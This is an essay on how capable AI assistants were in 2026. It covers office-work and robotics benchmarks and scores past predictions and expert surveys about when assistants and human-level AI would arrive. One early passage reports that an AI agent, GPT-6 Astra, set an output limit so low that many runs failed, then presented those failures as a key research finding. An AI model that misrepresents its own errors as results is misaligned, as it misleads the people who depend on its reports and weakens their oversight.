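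Much of the index is design, video and architecture, but models also did poorly on a test of ordinary office work. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes AA-Briefcase, in which models work through multi-week projects built from thousands of emails, chat threads, meeting transcripts and data files. The top model, Fable 5, met every criterion on only 3% of the tasks. This is a harsh standard, since a model with an independent 85% chance of meeting each of 20 criteria would meet them all only about 4% of the time, and human professionals would presumably miss some too. But on 31 of the 91 tasks, no model met even half of the criteria.

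Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and graded them by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of those standards on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over, but at 65% a manager would have rejected or sent back every piece of work.

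A person still has to check an assistant's work. While running a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented the failures as a key finding about the models it was studying. Someone who read only the finished report could easily have believed that finding.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models in November, including the two newest. None met the employee standard, though the two newest share the top spot on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. But Epoch has already dropped one task from the set because it had become too easy. Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

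### Tidy tests and untidy work

Critics say that tests overstate AI's abilities because they are tidier than real work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR's measure provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace office workers. He relies partly on differences between the tests and real work that METR itself listed. Software can score every task, which leaves little room for judgment. The agent doesn't have to deal with anybody else and rarely has to economise on a limited resource. A single mistake also rarely has serious consequences, whereas a bookkeeper who pays the wrong supplier can't simply run the task again.

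The people METR timed were also new to each task. Someone who has maintained a payroll program for years might fix in 15 minutes a fault that takes a newcomer two hours, and METR would count it as a two-hour task. METR therefore compares its tasks to work for a new hire or a freelancer. In follow-up work, it found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

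Training may widen the gap. *How to game the METR plot* notes that many of the longer tasks in METR's earlier suite were cybersecurity contests and machine-learning exercises, which the labs train on for their own reasons. The suite had only 14 tasks in the range that mattered most at the time, so one or two extra successes could lengthen a model's horizon considerably. Epoch AI found that the recent speed-up was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check a model's answers and reward the correct ones.

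The best evidence on the size of the gap between test results and real work comes from inside the labs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Their 50% horizon on real work, the task length at which they succeed half the time, was therefore around two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's 27 hours. At 80% success, Naam puts the horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous requests and broken tools, and nine minutes at Google. The horizons he derives from benchmark trends are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

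The objection is right that horizons on real work are shorter than those METR measures. How much this gap matters depends mainly on whether real-work horizons are growing as fast as METR's. If they are, it matters less than it seems to, because a tenfold gap is one year's growth at the current pace, and a gap of 33 to 41 times is about a year and a half's.

OpenAI's figures provide a rough check. Its agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks in March and 35% of tasks twice as long in October. The task length they could handle at a similar success rate therefore more than doubled in seven months, which is fast but could still be well short of METR's pace. Naam finds much slower growth at 80% success. These growth rates could both be right if agents are improving on hard tasks faster than they are eliminating occasional failures on easy ones, and an employer would care a great deal about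 those failures. Researchers may also have changed which tasks they gave the agents as the agents improved, which would make results from different months harder to compare.

A single time horizon doesn't show how much success varies by type of task. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports rates of 69% for communication and 58% for analysis. On the Remote Labor Index, the time a task takes a person doesn't predict whether models will fail. Models can finish some digital art in minutes when a person would need hours, but they can't transcribe a piece of music that a skilled person would write down quickly.

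Judgment remains a weak point. METR's November update included tasks that are hard to score, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When models designed new tests of AI, METR's staff found none of them useful, and models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. However, Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks. The best score on the Remote Labor Index, where people judge messy work, also rose sixfold in about nine months. A sceptic can fairly say that tests overstate what AI does at work today, but that doesn't show that progress is confined to tests with well-defined, easily scored tasks.

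### Robots and laundry

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave language models control of a simulated humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, for ten household and industrial tasks (*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, 2026). Each model had five practice runs per task and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It was then tested on ten new scenes per task, with different rooms and lighting. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, succeeding in 61 of 100 attempts.

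The models did far better at walking and pressing than at gripping. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that all nine models got full marks for finding their way around a warehouse, and Astra also got full marks for playing a toy piano. No model got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models put five dishes in the rack in total. Most adults could do either chore without practice, so 61% is far short of what household help requires.

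Longer jobs are harder still. Báo Mới's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot*, a Vietnamese news report, describes Robots' Last Exam, a November 2026 test with 16 complete workflows, such as preparing a drink in a café. Claude Fable 5.2 finished five of them using free-floating grippers. When the models had to control a simulated robot's body and arms, none of the nine models finished any. The difference suggests that much of the problem is controlling the body, not just planning.

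Robots are improving quickly, however. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that ranks robot-control systems, tracked five benchmarks. In August 2026 the best system succeeded at least 80% of the time on a quarter of the tasks, and three months later it did so on 43% of them. That share had risen by only eight percentage points in the year before that. Better control software can help even without a better model. Laurente-Ticong describes an experiment in which Astra used robot arms to stand three bottles upright. New controls raised its successes from five in ten to ten in ten and cut the median time from 16.6 minutes to four. But Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* notes that it is much easier to build a robot that does something once than one that does it hundreds of times a day for years, and these tests measure something closer to the first.

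### Which levels AI has reached

AI has reached the level of a conversational assistant and partly reached that of a task assistant. It can do most of the steps in an errand, and often the whole errand, but it fails too often for people to stop checking its work. It has not reached the level of a remote-worker assistant. An employer could already give it some single tasks, such as Epoch's basic charts, and perhaps one in six freelance projects, but someone would have to know which projects it could complete. Physical help around the house is further off than any of these.

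## Predictions about assistants: soon, or decades away

AI now converses well and completes many errands, so some old predictions about assistants can now be scored. A prediction counts if it gives a date, describes an ability, and has a checkable outcome. For example, "People will book hotels by talking to a computer by 2009" counts, but "Assistants will soon run our lives" does not, because "soon" is not a date and "run our lives" is not a specific ability.

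### A date on a professor's calendar

In October 1987, Apple's chief executive, John Sculley, ended a speech at a university computing conference by showing Knowledge Navigator, a five-minute film. In the film, a professor arrives at work and talks to a computer program that appears on his screen as a man in a bow tie. With the program's help, he checks his messages, does some research online and makes a video call to a colleague in Brazil.

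A blogger later worked out that the film is set on September 16, 2011, though nobody in it states the year. According to Gizmodo (2011), he relied on a calendar showing September 16 and the professor's request for a 2006 paper from "about five years ago". Apple launched Siri, its voice assistant, on October 4, 2011, and Gizmodo's writer was amazed that the film was only 18 days off.

Siri came out in 2011, close to the date in the film, but it was much less capable than the film's assistant. It could set an alarm or find a restaurant, but it couldn't track down a half-remembered paper and discuss the research. Language models learned to do that in the 2020s, so the film's forecast was at least a decade too early.

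Apple's Knowledge Navigator film may not have been a forecast. A member of the team that made it, writing for Dubberly Design Office (2007), says they had six weeks and about $60,000, and expected viewers to recognise it as science fiction because people talked to computers only in Star Trek and Star Wars. Bud Colligan, who paid for the film from his marketing budget, says in Dubberly Design Office's *How the Knowledge Navigator video came about* that his team made it because university customers were complaining that Apple had no vision, though it had "nothing to do with our product strategy". The press first saw it in January 1988, when Sculley repeated an earlier speech because Apple's head of products wasn't ready to present the real strategy. Reporters hailed the film as Apple's vision, and Sculley later appeared on the cover of Fortune holding the wooden model of the device.

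Elmer-DeWitt (2011), in *Intelligent assistant deja vu*, recalls the film as showing what Sculley assumed his engineers could soon build. He adds that researchers criticised it for raising expectations that computer science might never meet. The critics' claim also fails the rule, because "might never" has no date, but their claim has aged worse than the film. Collections of embarrassing predictions usually include the film and omit the critics' claim.

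### Simulated clerks by 2009

In a 1999 book, the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that in 2009 computers that understood speech would be everywhere and would handle routine business precisely. People would buy things and make reservations by talking to a simulated person on a screen, as if on a video call.

Kurzweil, in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, marked this forecast "partially correct". He said the capabilities all existed but were not yet ubiquitous, and probably wouldn't be for a few years. One of his examples was Siri, then a new app from a small company, which could book a table for someone trying to catch a cab. An outside assessment, *Kurzweil's predictions*, called the forecast a near-perfect description of Siri apart from the animated face, and rated it "somewhat true". One reader thought that rating too harsh, since most large companies already answered the phone with voice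 recognition.

Both ratings are generous, because Kurzweil's prediction was too early by well over a decade. The outside assessor had decided to be flexible about dates, though the date is the point in dispute. Callers to automated phone lines in 2009 also sometimes had to repeat a single word several times, which wasn't like talking to a person.

How accurate the book's predictions look depends heavily on who scores them. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010), Kurzweil counted 89 of his 108 predictions as entirely correct and 13 more as essentially correct, meaning that they would come true within a few years, for a total of 102 (94.4%). The magazine's reviewer, John Rennie, objected that many of the predictions had loopholes. For example, Kurzweil had predicted computer displays built into eyeglasses, and he defended this by pointing out that some existed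 and that he had never said they would be common. He could not defend his prediction about assistants in the same way because he had written that they would be "ubiquitous".

The same review mentions a Kurzweil forecast that has held up better, his $20,000 bet with the computing pioneer Mitchell Kapor that an AI would pass as human by 2029. Researchers objected at the time that nobody had any idea how to do it and that the date was highly unrealistic. The bet isn't due yet, but GPT-4.5 passed a five-minute Turing test in 2025, so their confidence looks misplaced.

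### Promises without dates

Some famous promises can't be right or wrong about timing. In a 2001 Scientific American article, Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the web, and his colleagues James Hendler and Ora Lassila described a "Semantic Web" whose pages would carry labels that software could read. In the article's opening story, a brother and sister have software agents arrange their mother's physical therapy, and the agents check her insurance, the clinics' ratings and the family's calendars.

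"The Semantic Web" (2001) precisely described software agents that could arrange medical appointments, but gave no year for their arrival. The plan required huge numbers of clinics and insurers to label their web pages in compatible ways, and most never did. The same obstacle held back shared ledgers. Today's agents can attempt the task because they read ordinary web pages, so the promise is coming true by a method the article did not describe.

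Predictions from the chatbot wave of 2016 are even harder to score, because few promoters said what a bot would be able to do by a given date. Facebook opened its Messenger app to bots that April, and Mark Zuckerberg talked about ordering flowers by message instead of phoning the shop. Most of the bots followed scripts and got stuck when a customer departed from them. Promoters were plainly too optimistic about how people would shop over the next few years.

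### The year of agents

In January 2025, AI's promoters made predictions for that year, which Newport collects in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" in 2025 and materially change what companies produce. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's product chief, said that ChatGPT would start doing things in the real world, such as filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms. Marc Benioff of the software company Salesforce predicted a "digital labor revolution" worth trillions of dollars. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, names OpenAI's Greg Brockman among those who declared 2025 the year of agents.

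Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology and work, concluded a year later that none of it had happened. Programmers had capable agents, but nobody had built an equivalent for other kinds of work. In one of his examples, ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's general-purpose agent, spent 14 minutes failing to choose a value from a drop-down menu on a property website. The Information reached a similar conclusion in late 2025. Salesforce, Microsoft, SAP and others had pitched about seven types of agent for office work such as finance, sales and HR, but the agents were not yet fully autonomous. Technology leaders were telling companies to lower their expectations.

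Newport is right about most office work, but he makes 2025 look worse than it was by leaving out its main success. He says coding agents such as Claude Code had become impressive in previous years, though Anthropic released Claude Code as a research preview in February 2025 and to everyone that May (Alberto, 2026, *Andrej Karpathy Joins Anthropic*).

General agents also improved faster than expected in 2025. On the original OSWorld test of computer errands, the best score rose from 24.5% to 72.6%, while the median forecaster had expected 60%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Agents still disappointed their users that year, because an assistant that fails at more than a quarter of simple errands makes more work for most people than it saves.

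The three executives' claims should be judged differently. Altman wrote "may", so strictly he could not have been wrong, though most readers took him to mean "will". Weil's examples are easier to check. By the end of 2025, agents could sometimes fill out a form or book a room, but not reliably enough to be left unsupervised. Benioff's claim about trillions had no clear deadline.

People also disagreed about what an agent was. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Willison (2025) recalls that he had accepted 2025 as the year of agents only a day before he heard Karpathy deny it. He then noticed that Karpathy used "agent" to mean something like an employee or an intern, while Willison preferred a different definition. By the usual engineering meaning, 2025 could reasonably be called the year of agents.

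Company leaders may have been only somewhat early. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, suggests that what they promised in six months usually took between six and 18. At that rate, a promise made in January 2025 for the end of that year should come true between the start of 2026 and the start of 2028. Coding agents arrived early in that range. The range leaves another year for general office agents, and in July 2026 Wiblin (2026) reported that models were still struggling with messy work. The experiments he describes include a real café and a real shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

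Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, correctly predicted that agents would be unreliable in 2025. He counts 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for that year as correct. Like Kurzweil, he graded his own predictions, though other evidence supports him on agents. He also told Newport that language models could never deliver what the companies had promised. That is a far bolder claim, and his success with a one-year forecast does little to support it.

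### Karpathy's decade

Sceptics especially welcomed Andrej Karpathy's support because he had helped found OpenAI and run AI at Tesla. In October 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, why he spoke of a decade of agents rather than a year. Karpathy replied that people in the industry were over-predicting. He had in mind an agent that a manager would hire like an employee or an intern, and he said nobody was giving agents that kind of work because "they just don't work". He said they weren't intelligent enough, couldn't operate a computer properly, and couldn't remember what they were told. He thought fixing all this would take about ten years.

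Patel pressed Karpathy on why it should be ten years and not one or fifty. Karpathy said he was relying on intuition from about 15 years of watching people make predictions and seeing how they turned out. The problems seemed solvable but difficult to him, and when he averaged it out, it felt like a decade.

Some of that experience came from Universe, an early OpenAI project in which he worked on an agent that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse. The agent was supposed to learn from rewards, but a program that clicks more or less at random almost never completes a task, so it gets almost no rewards. He now thinks that researchers had to build language models first. His forecast was a version of the argument from past hype, but it drew on much closer cases than blockchain, since he had seen people try to build the same thing too soon and had been one of them.

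His remarks became more negative as people repeated them. Roytburg (2025) described them as sending shockwaves through the tech world. The Information reported that he expected agents to take at least a decade, but he had said about a decade. According to a later headline, he called agents useless, although he had told Patel that the early ones were extremely impressive and that he used them daily. He did say, in a passage Alberto quotes, that the industry was pretending the models were better than they were. When programming, he mostly preferred autocomplete, which suggests the next piece of code as a person types.

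The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* (2026) describes a January post in which Karpathy said that he had written about 80% of his code by hand in November and left 20% to agents, and that the proportions had reversed in December. He called this the biggest change to his way of working in roughly two decades of programming, and said that agents had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence" in December.

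Karpathy went further in February. Coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", he wrote in a post quoted by Willison (2026), though he added that there were a number of caveats. His example, reported in The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work* (2026), was a dashboard for analysing video that would have taken him a weekend three months earlier. He described it in plain English, and an agent built it in 30 minutes, solving problems along the way. By March he had not written a line of code in months, according to Ma's *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn't written a line of code in months* (2026).

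### What he took back, and what he didn't

Karpathy took back his claim that agents don't work, but only for programming. In these later statements, he did not withdraw his estimate that it would take a decade to build an agent that a manager could hire like an intern for any kind of office job.

He still had many of the same complaints. In January he advised people to watch agents "like a hawk" when the code mattered. Agents made wrong assumptions and built on them without checking, seldom asked for clarification, and wrote 1,000 lines where 100 would do. He compared their mistakes to those of a hasty junior programmer, which is close to the intern he had said was ten years away, so much of the gap in his own field closed in about three months. The other problems he listed, such as agents' inability to learn from what they are told, matter more in jobs where the employee has to get to know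 a particular firm.

Better models probably explain only part of Karpathy's change of mind. On December 26 he wrote that he could be ten times more powerful if he properly combined the tools that had become available over the past year, and that not doing so felt like a lack of skill. Alberto says that many developers tried these tools seriously for the first time over the winter holidays. Some of what Karpathy noticed in December may therefore have been possible months earlier. If one of the best-known programmers in the field could fall behind on what agents can do, people who last tried an assistant two years ago should be very careful about saying what assistants can't do now.

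Karpathy joined Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, in May 2026. All of the statements above came before that, but he now has a financial interest in the subject.

His forecast for interns runs to about 2035, so it is too soon to call it wrong. But sceptics are wrong to quote the October interview as current, because besides the forecast it describes agents as they were in 2025, and that description went out of date almost at once.

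### Brooks and "no earlier than"

Rodney Brooks, whose four time scales put the spread of software at twenty years or more, published a long list of dated predictions on January 1, 2018, and promised to review it every year until 2050. Few forecasters have made themselves so easy to check. Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, reprints the list. It includes:

- A conversational agent that keeps track of long-term context and doesn't easily fall into recognisable patterns: laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2023, deployed in 2025.
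- A robot that can get around almost any American home, with its steps and clutter: laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2026, an expensive product no earlier than 2030, an affordable one no earlier than 2035.
- A robot that gives elderly people several kinds of physical help, such as getting out of bed and washing: no earlier than 2028.
- A robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog: no earlier than 2048.

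The first of these forecasts was good. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, a month before Brooks's earliest date, but it kept no information from one conversation to the next. Assistants that did were widely used by 2025. A strict reader could object that chatbots still have recognisable habits, in which case Brooks was too optimistic.

Brooks's robot forecasts have also held up. He says that nobody has solidly demonstrated any of the tasks in elderly care, so he marked his prediction about them correct 18 months early. He also hasn't seen a laboratory demonstration of a robot that can cope with a real, cluttered home.

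However, his method makes success too easy. A prediction of "no earlier than 2028" is wrong only if the robot arrives before 2028, so Brooks is right even if it never arrives. He acknowledges this. He now considers his dates for people on Mars wildly optimistic, yet expects to check them off as "not wrong" when they pass.

Some "no earlier than" predictions are riskier than others. Suppose a technology has a 5% chance of arriving in any given year. A forecaster who says in 2018 that it will come no earlier than 2023 has a 0.95⁵, or 77%, chance of being right. If the date is 2048 instead, the chance falls to 0.95³⁰, or 21%. The dog prediction is therefore risky, and Brooks will deserve credit if it holds, provided that people can agree on how to measure faithfulness. The forecast for conversational agents was less likely to be proved wrong by an early arrival, but it also named a year for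 deployment, so a late arrival could have proved it wrong too.

Brooks judges himself more harshly than his rule requires. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, he writes that his predictions held up pretty well but that he was "a little too optimistic" overall. Calling himself too optimistic makes sense only if he treats his earliest dates as rough guesses at when things would happen. On elderly care, he marks his prediction correct but admits he was far too optimistic about research funding.

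He is more lenient elsewhere. In 2018 Brooks predicted that a generally agreed "next big thing" in AI "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He counts language models as fulfilling this prediction, though he admits he had no idea they would be the next big thing. However, language models are a form of deep learning, since they are large neural networks with many layers. But when a technology seems to arrive sooner than he predicted, he asks whether it is exactly what people had promised. For example, he points out that Waymo's "driverless" taxis rely on remote staff, and on gig workers who come to close doors that passengers leave open.

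That second standard is sensible for assistants. If a hotel-booking agent quietly passes every tenth request to a call centre, the company has not built what it advertised. Brooks would be more convincing if he judged his successes as strictly.

### The predictions by level

| Level | Who and when | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversational | Brooks, 2018 | Agent with long-term context in laboratories no earlier than 2023, deployed in 2025 | About right |
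| Conversational | Kurzweil, in his bet with Kapor | An AI passes as human by 2029 | Not yet due, looks likely |
| Task | Apple's film, 1987 | Talking research assistant in 2011 | Probably not a forecast; too early if it was |
| Task | Kurzweil, 1999 | Simulated people handle purchases and bookings everywhere by 2009 | Too early |
| Task | Berners-Lee and colleagues, 2001 | Software agents arrange medical appointments | No date |
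| Task | Weil, 2025 | ChatGPT fills out forms and books hotels in 2025 | Too early for dependable use |
| Task | Marcus, for 2025 | Agents are not reliable | Right |
| Remote worker | Altman, 2025 | Agents "may" join the workforce in 2025 | Can't be wrong as worded; too early outside programming |
| Remote worker | Karpathy, October 2025 | Agents fit to hire like interns in about ten years | Not yet due; looks too late for programming |
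| Physical help | Brooks, 2018 | Robot helps elderly people with several tasks no earlier than 2028 | Almost certainly right |
| Physical help | Brooks, 2018 | Robot as attentive as a dog no earlier than 2048 | Not yet due |
| Physical help | Marcus, for 2026 | Home robots are "all demo and very little product" | Due at the end of December |

All the clear misses came from people who expected task assistants too soon. Anyone who scored only predictions whose deadlines have passed would conclude that promoters of assistants are usually wrong and sceptics usually right.

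### Why failed promises fill the list

Part of that pattern arises because the optimists' dates pass first, so until the technology arrives, only their forecasts can be shown to be wrong. Suppose that in 2016 ten promoters said a certain assistant would arrive in five years, ten sceptics said thirty, and it actually arrives in 2030. A reviewer in 2026 would find that all ten promoters had missed and no sceptic had, even though the promoters were off by nine years and the sceptics by 16.

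Memory adds to the effect, as it does with lists of overhyped technologies, because people tend to remember failed predictions of success better than failed predictions of failure. People still watch Apple's film, but someone who was told in 2010 that computers would never hold a conversation had little reason to recall that prediction when they started using ChatGPT.

Sceptics have also made fewer predictions that can be checked. Few researchers who doubted assistants in the 2010s gave a year for when one would arrive. They were more likely to give dates for human-level AI in general, or to say that nobody knew how to build it. Some sceptics are now more specific. *2025 in AI predictions*, a catalogue of forecasts from that year, includes one by Taylor G. Lunt that AI will not substantially speed up software projects by the end of 2027. People may disagree about what counts as "substantially",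 but the forecast has a clear deadline.

### Software and robots

Claims that an ability was decades away, or might never come, have held up less well for software than for robots. The critics of Apple's film, the researchers who dismissed Kurzweil's 2029 date, and Karpathy in his comments on coding agents all now look too pessimistic to some degree. None of the table's sceptical forecasts about robots has failed.

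This sample is small and lopsided. Brooks made most of the robot forecasts and worded them so that a late arrival wouldn't count against him, and the boldest still has 21 years left. Robots are also improving quickly in tests, and a similar list written in 2019 would have shown that people who doubted machines could hold a conversation were doing well too.

There are still good reasons to expect a difference between software assistants and robots. A company can send a better software assistant to a billion people overnight, but a better robot has to be built, delivered and made safe around a frail person on a staircase. One of Brooks's companies has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes, and he says real homes are hard for robots to work in. He says the humanoids in promotional videos walk through film sets with wide, clear paths and no people. Marcus cites him on the same point. Brooks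 has a stake in the matter, since his current company sells a different kind of robot, for warehouses and factories.

In his newest forecast for humanoids, Brooks predicts that the dexterity of deployed robots will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036. "Pathetic" is vague, but the prediction could be proven wrong before then. If a family could buy a robot in 2031 that buttoned a toddler's coat and peeled an orange, Brooks would have a hard time scoring the prediction as correct.

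## Collected predictions and surveys of experts

Few people have predicted when human-level assistants will arrive, but many have given dates for human-level AI in general. Since the 1970s researchers have also polled groups of specialists, including people who never sought publicity for their views and so don't appear in lists of famous predictions.

### Famous promises and a forgotten poll

Herbert Simon, who helped write some of the first AI programs, predicted in a 1965 book that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. In 1970, Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, a founder of MIT's AI laboratory, as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being was three to eight years away. Minsky later said that the magazine had misquoted him. No such machine had been built by 1978, the latest date implied by the Life quotation, or by 1985,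 Simon's deadline.

In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to Britain's science funders that AI research had achieved far less than promised, and Britain soon stopped funding most of the work. The US military's research agency also cut its AI funding. Funding returned in the 1980s for expert systems, which apply rules collected from specialists. Hayes-Roth made his prediction about law, medicine and finance during that boom. Companies found the systems brittle and expensive to maintain, and funding collapsed again around the end of the decade.

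Someone who knows only this history could easily conclude that AI researchers in general expected thinking machines by the 1980s. Most of them didn't. In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in machine intelligence or close to it. He asked how many years it would take for computers to show intelligence at adult human level. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reprint the five points on his graph:

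| Answer | Year implied | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1977 | 0 |
| 10 years | 1982 | 1 |
| 20 years | 1992 | 17 |
| 50 years | 2022 | 19 |
| More than 50 years | After 2022 | 25 |

Müller and Bostrom label the responses as percentages, but they add up to 62, so they are probably head counts, which doesn't change the proportions. About 29% of those who answered expected human-level machines within 20 years and were badly wrong. Another 31% said 50 years, which was also too early, since ChatGPT, released in 2022, couldn't do everything an adult can. The remaining 40% said more than 50 years and have been right so far.

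The median answer in 1972 was 50 years, or 2022. If human-level AI arrives in 2030, that forecast will have been eight years too early, which would be remarkably good over such a long period. If it arrives in 2060, the error will be 38 years. The graph also has no point between 20 and 50 years, so some of the 19 people may have had a date like 2010 in mind. Still, critics who judge the whole field by its famous promises are relying on the views of its optimists, since the typical specialist was far more cautious than Simon.

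### Ninety-five dates in a spreadsheet

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analysed a database of 257 predictions about AI made from 1950 onwards, rather than relying on anecdotes. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had collected the predictions for the Singularity Institute, a research organisation concerned with advanced AI. Only 95 of them gave a timeline for human-level AI.

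Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year. He used the midpoint if the prediction gave a range, the named year if it gave a year with a 50% chance, and the median answer if it came from a group of experts. Some predictions were for AI slightly below or well above human level, and he left their dates unchanged because the two kinds were about equally common.

These rules affect the results. A prediction that AI will arrive "within about 100 years" can become a date 50 years away, while "in about 100 years" becomes a date 100 years away, though the two may mean nearly the same thing. A poll of 67 specialists counts as one prediction, just like a journalist's guess.

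Armstrong and Sotala tested the old joke that AI is always about 20 years away. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%). They called this weak evidence of a preference for such dates. One explanation they discuss is that a forecast of about 20 years makes the forecaster's work seem relevant but can't be proved wrong before the forecaster's career ends. They also tested whether people predict that AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. The data gave this idea little support, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

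Fifteen of the predictions that Armstrong and Sotala examined had already failed, and those had put AI about as far ahead as the others did. Armstrong and Sotala inferred that recent predictions might well suffer from the same biases. This is a good reason to widen the error bars on recent predictions, but it doesn't show that their dates are too early. Someone who says every year that AI is 20 years away will be wrong every year except one, so his predictions don't help determine whether AI is five years away or fifty.

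The paper's other well-known conclusion, that expert predictions looked just like those of amateurs, came from a misread spreadsheet. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts, found that the published data had no column recording who was an expert. Grace (2016) explains in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the pair had apparently used a column recording how each person reached a prediction, where one possible entry was "expert authority". A journalist who relied on an expert's opinion could therefore count as an expert, while an AI researcher who gave a detailed argument could count as an amateur. Kurzweil and Brooks each appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction and pointed out that Grace could find the mistake only because he and Armstrong had made their data public.

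Predictions differ considerably when people are sorted by their actual field. Armstrong's recount for Grace found that 54% of predictions by researchers working specifically on AGI put it 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% for other AI researchers. AI Impacts (2015) also cleaned up the database and found that the median prediction made since 2000 was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. These medians rest on only 13 and 16 people, but the 18-year gap is large. AGI researchers may know more about the problem, or they may have chosen it because they already thought it was nearly solved.

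People with a startling date have more reason to publish it, and AI Impacts found two further signs that published predictions lean towards near dates. The median prediction in its database put AI 30 years ahead, and the six earliest predictions all put it closer. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, all six would do so only 1.6% of the time (0.5⁶). Surveys also tended to give dates roughly a decade later than public statements by similar people did, although about half of the surveys showed no clear difference.

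### What AI researchers say when asked

In 2006 many leading AI researchers attended AI@50, a conference marking the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth workshop where the field got its name. Organisers asked when, at the earliest, machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who answered, 50 said in more than 50 years and another 50 said never, together about four in five. Only nine expected it within 25 years, or by 2031. One might have expected more optimism from this group. It is too early to say whether the majority was right, and simulating every aspect of human intelligence is a much harder standard than doing a bookkeeper's job.

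Müller and Bostrom's surveys in 2012 and 2013 produced much nearer dates. They asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), defined as a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The median respondent gave it a 10% chance by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. HLMI didn't arrive by 2022, but that hardly counts against the respondents, since their median estimate for that date was only 10%.

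The 2040 figure depends heavily on who replied. Of the 170 respondents, 72 had attended conferences on AGI and its effects, and their median was 2040. The other three groups, which included 29 of the field's 100 most-cited authors, gave medians of 2048 to 2050. The conference-goers also responded at a much higher rate, 65% compared with 29% for the most-cited authors. If the most-cited authors had responded at the same rate, the combined date would probably have been later.

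AI Impacts has run larger surveys since 2016 of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. Its stricter definition of HLMI requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), compares the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which were run before and after ChatGPT's release. The median date for HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047, and the date for full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116.

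*Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, reports newer figures than those from 2023. They come from a survey that AI Impacts carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The median forecast had moved to 2042 for HLMI and to 2098 for the automation of all occupations. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses, received replies from about 10%, and analysed 1,580 responses. It thinks researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, since those companies now publish less at the conferences from which it took names. These researchers see new models first, but they also have the most money at stake in them.

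The series helps test whether researchers always say that AI is 20 years away. If they did, the predicted date would move one year later every year. Instead it moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2042 in the 2024 survey, and the wait shrank from 45 years to 18. The researchers were evidently responding to something other than habit. But 18 years is within the range that Armstrong and Sotala found so common, and a sceptic could say that the answers have merely settled at the usual figure. If researchers surveyed in 2030 still say 18 years, that will be good evidence for the sceptic's view.

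The change in forecasts doesn't show that the earlier respondents were wrong. HLMI hasn't arrived, so those who said 2060 may still turn out to be closer than those who said 2042.

### Fifty-six years from a change of wording

The two medians from December 2024 are hard to reconcile. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, they can do every task in a surgeon's or judge's job, and should therefore be able to do every occupation. Yet the median date for that was 2098, 56 years later.

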